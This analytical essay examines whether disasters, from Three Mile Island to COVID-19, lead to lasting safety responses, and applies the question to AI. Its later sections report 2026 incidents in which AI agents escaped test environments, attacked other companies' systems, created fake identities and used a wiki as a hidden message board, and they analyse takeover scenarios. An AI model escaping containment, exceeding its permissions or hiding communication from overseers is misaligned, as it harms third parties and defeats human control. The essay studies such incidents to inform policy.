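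How often disasters prompt a response depends on what counts as a response. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda. Policy change is a stricter standard. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Sweden held a referendum and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Chernobyl was far worse, and its fallout reached Sweden, but the government did not speed up the phase-out despite intense public pressure. At the end of 2010, about two thirds of the Swedish plants were still running. Zsuzsanna Csereklyei recounts this history in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013) and cites research by Daniel Nohrstedt that attributes the referendum mainly to politicians' short-term interests.

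A government that responds to a disaster may not reduce the risk of another. Deegan observes in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making* that policy after extreme events often focuses on relief instead of prevention. Attention to one danger can also weaken defences against another. A study of Hurricane Katrina, summarised on the Scholars Strategy Network's page on Birkland, found that the focus on homeland security after the September 11 attacks had eroded the American government's ability to manage natural disasters.

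### Nuclear power after three accidents

On March 28, 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Nobody was injured, but American utilities ordered no new reactors for at least the next 24 years. Figures from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* also show that orders had fallen substantially before the accident.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at year end |
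|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

From 1975 to 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Koomey and Hultman, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, attribute the slump largely to economics. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to 3% after the oil shocks, leaving utilities with too many power stations, and interest rates rose to around 20%. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident delayed some reactors already under construction and made them more expensive, but they think the other causes together did more to prevent new orders.

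Existing reactors also kept running through the slump. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished those they had ordered earlier. But the accident changed how companies ran their reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, the industry set up an institute that inspects each member's plants every 18 to 24 months.

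*Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) analysed reactor construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 to separate the effect of accidents from other causes. Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States but no detectable effect worldwide. Chernobyl, in 1986, reduced construction worldwide, though the effect wore off in some regions after 10 to 30 years. Csereklyei's 2013 paper cites a study by Matthew Fuhrmann that found a significant effect for both accidents. The findings may differ partly because construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977, so a model's estimate of Three Mile Island's effect can easily include a decline that was already under way.

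Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that after Chernobyl the average country with nuclear power added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before. The decline was largest in democracies, and the paper argues that fossil fuel companies took advantage of public fear. In the US election cycle after the accident, these companies' campaign donations rose by about 40% relative to other firms' donations. Their donations also became associated with votes against nuclear power. This fits Birkland's finding that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster.

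However, Makarin and colleagues measure growth in the number of operating reactors, which lags behind orders by many years. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so that number would have levelled off around 1990 even without Chernobyl.

After Chernobyl, engineers upgraded the other reactors of the same Soviet design, which were the most dangerous. But Makarin and colleagues find that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because they had built so few replacements. They report a rate of about 1,000 core-damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years for older designs, compared with 3 to 60 for newer ones. The slowdown in construction therefore kept safer reactors from being built and prolonged the use of more dangerous ones. A halt to new AI models would likewise leave existing models in use, but the newer models may be the more dangerous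 ones because they are more capable.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 led to safety reviews of every operating nuclear plant in the world, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), but national policies differed widely. Japan shut down all its reactors and restarted the first under new rules in August 2015. Germany, which had recently extended the lives of its reactors, reversed that decision and closed the last one in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) says the accident slowed expansion mainly in Japan and Western Europe, while China, India and Russia went on planning and building dozens of reactors.

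Nuclear power has since recovered worldwide. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, as IntelliNews reported in *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). But construction has shifted toward China and Russia. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*, builders started work on nine reactors in China and one in Russia in 2025, and 94% of the reactors begun over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. The United States now aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed for economic reasons and which its owner plans to restart.

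### What replaced the missing reactors

Much of the electricity that the missing reactors would have generated came from fossil fuels, whose pollution kills people. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They calculate that the world has 389 fewer reactors than it would otherwise have had, and multiply that number by about 820,000 life-years lost per missing reactor.

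They warn against taking the result literally, with good reason. They attribute 141 million of the lost life-years to the United States by assuming that its reactor fleet would have kept growing as before, although orders had stopped eight years before Chernobyl. They also credit each reactor that was not built with the health benefit of a whole power plant, but many plants have more than one reactor. In the United States, 94 reactors share 54 sites. They also could not estimate how many lives the slowdown saved by preventing meltdowns.

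Evidence from individual countries depends less on guesses about what would have happened over decades. Makarin and colleagues cite a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which found that Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima increased air pollution and cost society three to eight billion euros a year.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices, and people used less heating. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the resulting deaths in very cold weather outnumbered deaths from the accident. A research brief on the study puts the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If the study's estimate is extrapolated to the whole country, deaths from higher prices would have exceeded that total within four years. The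 abstract of the 2021 published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports deaths from the cold but drops the comparison with the accident.

Deaths caused by a substitute are a reason not to halt a technology, but they change the probability of existential catastrophe only if the substitute itself carries existential risk. Coal carries little, but secret military AI projects that replaced public ones might carry much more.

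### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities. The most controversial ones make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents. Workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a flu sample turned out to contain a deadly bird flu strain, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody died, but in October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.

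The pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017. It covered only US government-funded work of the kind that most worried critics, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said the pause initially stopped 21 projects and that his agency later exempted ten. Scientists could still study unaltered viruses, which was less risky but did not let them answer all the same questions.

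A review process for risky proposals replaced the pause, and in 2019 the government allowed two bird flu projects to resume. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The earlier near miss had stopped some of the most dangerous work for three years but had not settled the policy.

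### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Faulty data from a single sensor had caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, even after estimating in December that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

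China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second fatal crash, in March 2019. The United States followed two days later, after most other countries had done so. Airlines flew older aircraft for longer and cancelled some flights, until the COVID-19 pandemic removed most of the demand. The FAA lifted its ban after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how far the software could override the pilots. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

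The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was almost worldwide and precisely targeted the dangerous part of the technology. Regulators had unusual advantages because they could identify every aircraft, each country controlled its own airspace, and two similar crashes pointed to the same cause. Even so, they grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and the repair did not fix Boeing's wider quality problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it.

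### Pandemic prevention after COVID-19

COVID-19 is a test of whether a very large disaster leads governments to pay for prevention. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The United States approved about $4.6 trillion in relief and other pandemic spending. In September 2021, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, which was about 1.4% of the $4.6 trillion. Congress never funded the full proposal.

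International efforts went further but also fell short. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in outside funding for pandemic preparedness. A new Pandemic Fund raised about $2 billion in its first two years. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the rules for sharing pathogens and the benefits of research for later negotiation. The United States had already announced that it was leaving WHO.

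Some responses to Covid-19 may have made the next pandemic harder to control. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health authorities. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although such vaccines had been among the main successes of the pandemic response. No dangerous technology was halted worldwide, and much of the extra money went to relief. The pandemic killed millions but led to less lasting prevention than its scale might suggest.

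### Limits of the historical comparison

People remember Three Mile Island and Chernobyl partly because they seemed to have such large consequences. Csereklyei's 2013 paper lists other nuclear accidents rated at least as severe as Three Mile Island, including Chalk River in Canada in 1952, Windscale in Britain in 1957 and Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. Few people credit any of these with slowing nuclear power, and she found no worldwide effect from Lucens. A worse accident than any of the three, at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union in 1957, received very little news coverage because it happened at a military site. The international severity scale dates from 1990, and its database omits most earlier events except a few spectacular ones. Anyone who uses famous disasters to estimate the usual response will therefore probably overestimate it.

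The measured drop in American reactor orders after Three Mile Island also depends on the starting year. Orders fell to zero, which is a drop of 42 a year from the 1973 level but only two a year from the 1978 level. Neither figure can be taken as the accident's effect, because nobody knows how many reactors utilities would have ordered without it. Demand might have recovered in the 1990s, or cheap gas might have kept nuclear power out of the market anyway.

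Competition to develop most of these technologies was also weaker than it is for AI. A country that stopped building reactors could burn coal or gas instead without falling behind its rivals militarily. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI, and the world's stockpile of warheads kept growing for seven years after Three Mile Island. Military aims could also make reactors less safe. According to Csereklyei's 2013 paper, Soviet engineers compromised the safety of the reactor type used at Chernobyl by designing it to produce weapons-grade plutonium as well as electricity.

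Commercial competition alone doesn't rule out a halt. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, but regulators still grounded the MAX. Airlines could use other aircraft, though, and no government believed it would lose a war by grounding the plane. Governments that see AI as decisive for their security have a stronger reason to keep developing it after an accident, especially if a rival does.

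A national response also reduces a global risk less than a worldwide response would. Suppose two countries each contribute half of the worldwide takeover hazard, and a disaster halves the hazard in only one of them. The worldwide multiplier is then 0.75. In the earlier example with a 5% yearly chance of disaster, the 20-year takeover risk falls from 33.0% to 30.4%, compared with 27.7% if the hazard halved in both countries. If the other country speeds up and its hazard rises by half, the multiplier returns to 1 and the disaster does not reduce the worldwide risk.

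## How AI developers and governments responded to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems. The attack hurt nobody, but OpenAI paused part of its training, and within two months the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing a slower pace for the whole industry. These events are the most direct evidence so far on whether AI incidents help prevent later catastrophes. But they are hard to interpret because the developers were also reacting to their new models' capabilities and to alarm among their own staff.

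### The July breach and the first pause

The idea of slowing AI development predated the breach. On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. By late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society might need to "buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). A proposal was therefore already available, which is one of Kingdon's conditions for policy change.

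On July 20, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and moved to shut it down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hundreds had joined the attack. The agents also broke into four other, unnamed services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, including some in which agents attacked government websites in the United States and Australia or leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

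In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then admitted that it had kept the episode quiet and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used the wiki as a message board, and Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to such a board during months of training.

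Other developers had milder incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also gone beyond their limits in testing, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests. These included attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions.

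OpenAI announced its first slowdown on August 7, after tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's safety rules class this level of ability as "critical". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

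OpenAI made the larger announcement on August 18. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. It had already ended, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other tasks involving Astra remained on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

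The breach initially slowed only the company that caused it. Anthropic did not follow. A few days earlier, it had published a 186-page report concluding that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### From one company's pause to a shared argument

Siddiqui reported on September 11 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). A day later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

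In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown him what a misaligned swarm might do. He accepts that the damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

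His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't by itself slow progress.

On September 20, another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment. While working on an information search without permission to use the internet, it sent questions to a public chatbot. The direct harm was trivial, but Kahn points out that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it tightened its security. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the repair. On October 23 it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes stronger containment and the resumption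 of training.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The start moved from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

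On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### How much development actually slowed

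OpenAI had released Astra as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, five weeks after pausing some of its work on the model. Siddiqui reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was straining its computers. The extra security work may have made Astra safer, but it delayed the release by weeks at most.

Progress had also sped up. Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He gave no figure, but an acceleration can outweigh a short pause. A developer that doubles its pace but stops completely for six weeks of the year still gets about 77% further that year than it would have at the old pace without stopping.

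Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair way to judge how much ground Anthropic might lose, but a poor way to judge how much the delay helps everyone else. When somebody first builds a dangerous system depends on the fastest developer, so if a rival is ahead or catches up, Anthropic's delay may not change that date at all.

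With the earlier example's takeover hazard of 2% a year, a six-week stop by every developer would reduce the 20-year risk from 32.97% to 32.81%, assuming the hazard fell to zero during the stop. A permanent cut of only 0.6% in the hazard, from 2% a year to about 1.99%, would reduce the risk by the same amount. The value of these pauses therefore depends almost entirely on whether the security and alignment work done during them lasts. The announcements are more encouraging about this than the length of the pauses suggests. OpenAI rebuilt its test environments, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety.

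Lifland (2026), a critic of the companies, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research immediately to gain time to negotiate one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to raise safety standards also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence.

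### What governments did

The American government's most forceful intervention came before the Hugging Face breach and was unrelated to it. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. Anthropic and OpenAI also had to deal with an officially voluntary federal review process, and the government had still not published its details in August, according to Axios.

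The June order kept two models off the market for 19 days, longer than OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning. But the order was an export control on who could use finished models. Such a control does little about the risk that Amodei and OpenAI described after July, which arises before release, while a company is still training and testing a model.

After the breach, the pressure from Washington was mostly political. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported in August that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. In his November essay, Amodei cites a White House accord on superintelligence that recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomes a hotline through which the United States and China can report incidents to each other, which could keep either country from mistaking an escaped system for an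 attack. Neither the accord nor the hotline requires companies to train more slowly. Amodei's proposed legislation would, because one of its five elements is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses have been voluntary, and the companies can end them at any time.

### Incidents, capabilities and staff warnings

The companies gave different reasons for different slowdowns, so a forecaster who attributes everything that followed the July breach to the breach itself will overestimate the effect of an incident.

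| Announced | What slowed | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Some of OpenAI's internal work on Astra | Until the work met new security rules | Measured cyber capability |
| August 18 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The July breach and Astra's capability |
| September 25 | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | Until OpenAI had closed and tested the gap | The escape on September 20 |
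| November 30 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

Only the September pause followed from an incident alone, so it is the clearest evidence that a nearly harmless event can stop training at the company responsible within days. The August 7 slowdown would presumably have happened without any breach, because OpenAI's own rules required it to have suitable safeguards before developing such a model further (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). For the pause announced on August 18, OpenAI named both causes and added that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. It is impossible to know how long that pause would have been with only one of those causes.

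The November delay is harder to classify than Anthropic's statement suggests. No incident at the company prompted it, but two months earlier Amodei had named the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. His other reason, AI's growing contribution to its own development, did not depend on the breach. The breach may therefore have made the delay start earlier or last longer, or it may have had no effect.

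Staff warnings are not among the official reasons, but they probably mattered. Axios lists four senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Siddiqui also connects Altman's interest in a joint pause to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. Employees were reacting to the incidents too, so the breach had part of its effect through their pressure. But the breach was not the only source of that pressure, since Anthropic's staff had signed the July letter although the breach was not Anthropic's.

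### The narrower response to misuse

Known misuse has not led to comparable pauses. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that the attackers got into a small number of their targets. The company banned the accounts, warned the victims, worked with the authorities and improved its detection methods. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in September, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 in November, 11 days after publishing its findings.

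The size of the harm evidently didn't decide the response. The espionage was deliberate, had real victims and may have benefited a rival state. By those standards it was worse than an agent's unauthorised questions to a chatbot, yet only the chatbot incident led anyone to stop training.

A better explanation is that each company acted on the activity that seemed to be causing the problem. Spies misuse a finished product, so the developer can close their accounts and leave everyone else's open. When agents escape during training or testing, the danger comes from the company's own research, and continuing it risks another escape, so a pause is the obvious precaution. The comparison can't prove this explanation, because it involves different companies in different years and models were much more capable by 2026. But it gives forecasters reason to estimate responses to misuse and to loss of control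 separately, instead of using one multiplier for "AI incidents".

OpenAI slowed down once out of fear of future misuse, in August, when Astra's test results implied that malicious users could use it as a powerful weapon. But the same ability would also have made Astra harder to contain, and most of the new measures dealt with containment.

### From small incidents to a mass-casualty disaster

In 2026, OpenAI stopped twice because of incidents that killed nobody. This refutes one objection to forestalling, that developers in a close race will never slow down until many people have died. In the illness-death model, protective events could therefore be far more frequent than the disasters in Samotsvety's forecast, which kill more than a million people. But each protective event would probably have a hazard multiplier only slightly below 1.

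It is uncertain whether these responses reduced the hazard at all. OpenAI acknowledged dozens of incidents from before July 20 and, by late September, only one from the two months after. This drop overstates the improvement to the extent that OpenAI did less training in those two months, which left fewer opportunities for an escape, but understates it to the extent that closer monitoring made escapes more likely to be noticed. The count may also be incomplete. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. Even a reliable count of escapes would measure only a precursor of misaligned takeover. Escapes might become rarer for ordinary security reasons while more capable systems grew more dangerous.

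An incident that nobody discovers or discloses can't provoke a response, and the public learned about the wiki only because outsiders pieced the story together. A list of well-known incidents therefore overstates how often incidents lead to change, as a list of famous nuclear accidents does. A mass-casualty disaster, however, couldn't be kept quiet for weeks.

The events of 2026 give no reason to expect that thousands of deaths would stop the industry for years just because a harmless escape stopped one company for days or weeks. The companies that paused owned the systems that had failed, understood what had gone wrong and could resume once they had repaired it. After a large disaster, governments would probably make many of the decisions, under public pressure and perhaps in conflict with one another, and the system responsible might have no owner able to switch it off. The Commerce Department's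 order in June may be a better guide to that situation than any of the companies' pauses. The government acted quickly and could compel obedience, but it restricted foreigners' access to finished models and did not restrict the training of new ones.

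## Whether a misuse disaster would make a misaligned takeover less likely

A terrorist attack that used AI to kill many thousands of people would put far more pressure on governments and developers than the incidents of 2026 did. But a response to misuse would not automatically make a misaligned takeover less likely. Six things have to happen first:

1. The disaster comes before AI systems are capable of a takeover.
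2. Investigators trace it to AI, and the public believes them.
3. Governments respond.
4. Their response slows the development of the most capable models instead of only restricting public access.
5. Rival states slow down too.
6. Researchers use the extra time to reduce misalignment.

Suppose each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If the later risk of takeover halves when all six succeed and is unchanged otherwise, a misuse disaster lowers that risk by only 13% on average. The disaster could also raise the risk when a step fails. If it raises the risk by half in a quarter of the cases where a step fails, the average reduction shrinks to about 4%.

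These figures treat each step as all or nothing, which is too strict. A slowdown in one country still helps somewhat even if its rivals don't slow down. But the calculation shows why someone can find every step plausible and still expect little protection.

### Timing and attribution

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for a disaster that alerts people to a greater danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt at takeover that left people time to stop it, so a disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Even *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous writer lc, doubts that a misaligned system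 able to kill millions would stop there.

Misuse is a more plausible source of early warnings than a failed takeover, because terrorists supply the goal and do much of the work, so the AI system needs to be good at only part of the task. The warning could still come too late. Rob Bensinger, replying to lc, thought the most useful warning would be an accident with a narrow AI system 20 to 40 years before AGI, which might delay AGI by about five years. He suspected AGI was less than 20 years away, and expected a very late warning to help only a little.

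Tracing the disaster to AI may also be hard. Another commenter on lc's post, Donald Hobson, imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. In his scenario, some experts blame an AI system that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later the case against AI is fairly convincing, but the public is unsure, the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which system was responsible.

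The cause is obvious in lc's scenario, where a large technology company releases AI agents, customers install them in household devices, infrastructure and military equipment, and the agents openly turn against people. An engineered pandemic would be closer to Hobson's case. The pathogen's genome might show no trace of AI's help, and scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The best evidence might be the attackers' conversations with a chatbot, which the developer might have deleted or prefer not to disclose. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer would have records to search.

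### Whether governments would turn on the developers

The post answered an argument, which lc attributed to the writer David Chapman and others, that governments would do little after an AI disaster because they did little after COVID-19 to prevent another pandemic. lc replied that pandemics are natural events with nobody obvious to punish, whereas an AI disaster would have a company behind it. The accident at Three Mile Island has not been conclusively linked to any deaths, yet in lc's account it led to rules that made new American reactors too expensive to build. lc predicted that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame millions of deaths on a large AI laboratory. lc expected the response to be large, though much of it would be wasteful or misdirected, like the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

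Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than this suggests, since American reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. Commenters offered other reasons to expect more regulation after an AI disaster than after a pandemic. One, Bucky, noted that governments find it easier to pass a law that limits growth than to spend public money, because the loss from slower growth is less obvious. Leosha Trushin argued that people react most strongly to sudden, unexpected deaths that could happen to anyone, and that regulating AI research would cost less than preventing pandemics. But Trushin added that people might take the first AI disaster as the upper limit of what AI could do.

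Yudkowsky and Soares offer gain-of-function research as a counterexample. Few scientists do this work and, according to the book, its benefits have been negligible, so a ban would have done little harm. Even a small chance that a laboratory had caused COVID-19 should have justified one. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing around the world, largely without restriction. lc had already answered a similar point by saying that American laboratories faced no new rules because the virus did not come from them. Another commenter, burmesetheater, replied that it may well have come from a laboratory somewhere, but that the story was too complicated for activists to use. An AI disaster could be just as complicated, and powerful institutions would have even more reason to protect AI.

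A misuse disaster also weakens lc's argument at its most important point, because the company is no longer the only one to blame. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist killing much of the population with an AI-designed pathogen. In their scenario, the laboratories respond that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and ask for permission to rush ahead with better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the laboratories say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution is a smarter one.

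Those replies would be self-serving but partly right. More capable AI might speed up the search for a vaccine, and voters would want one during a pandemic. The public's reaction would probably depend on how the attackers got AI help. If a developer had ignored evidence that its safeguards didn't work, the disaster would look much like the one lc describes. If the attackers had used a foreign model, or one that anybody could download, the leading American companies might end up with fewer competitors and more government support.

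### Whether the slowdown would reach the dangerous projects

Governments could respond forcefully to a misuse disaster without reducing the danger of takeover. In the discussion of lc's post, burmesetheater pointed out that nuclear regulation largely exempted military uses. The equivalent for AI would be to ban ordinary people from buying powerful chips while the laboratories kept working toward AGI. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 fits this pattern.

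Restricting research itself would be harder. lc imagined restrictions somewhere between the approval process for new drugs and the obstacles to building a nuclear fusion plant. TekhneMakre, another commenter, objected that governments can't ban large clusters of chips without stopping much other computing, and that developers could disguise AI work as something else. Banning only what resembled the cause of the accident would do little to slow AGI. lc conceded that the delay might be small. A third participant, anonymousaisafety, thought that the answer depended on hardware, and that regulation would fail if anyone could build AGI on an old laptop but could be surprisingly effective if only large corporations could afford the specialised equipment. Training a frontier model currently takes an enormous data centre, so training new models is easier to regulate than the misuse of models people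 have already downloaded.

The attack would also show every government how powerful a weapon AI could be. Some might try to keep AI from terrorists while building more of it for their own armed forces, as in Barak's scenario of secret programmes in the United States and China. A severe pandemic would make matters worse by taking up officials' time and money for years. Data centres need few staff, so AI development could continue through a lockdown that stopped most other work, including treaty negotiations.

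If the United States slowed down, other countries might not. Jackson Wagner, commenting on lc's post, expected a warning to stop the most advanced projects for a while, after which others would appear abroad or in secret. He predicted that AGI would then arrive later but be less likely to be aligned. He thought a warning would help on balance only if it led to worldwide suppression of AI research at least as aggressive as current efforts against nuclear proliferation. lc was less worried about secrecy, because a project that had to hide would also have to improve its security.

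The last step is to use the time well. A misuse disaster would mainly show people the need for vaccines, DNA screening and better safeguards against malicious users, none of which gives an AI system better goals. Another commenter on lc's post, ryan_b, expected Congress to fund and regulate safety by its own criteria, which might accidentally outlaw some of the most promising approaches. He also feared that researchers would stop thinking about the ethics of their work once they had rules to follow.

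Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers could learn enough from a disaster. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft, and 15 of the next 16 missions succeeded. AI developers don't know in detail how their systems work, so they often can't find the cause of a failure and instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This objection is weaker for misuse, where the failure may be an ordinary one, such as a missing safeguard. But fixing that kind of failure would also do the least to prevent a takeover.

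### Preparing before a disaster

Both sides accept that a disaster would not be enough by itself. Bensinger wrote that a warning would move civilisation from failure to success only if it was already very close to success, and lc agreed. Bensinger had more hope for slower cultural changes, such as an excellent alignment podcast becoming popular among AI researchers and leading them to discuss the danger seriously.

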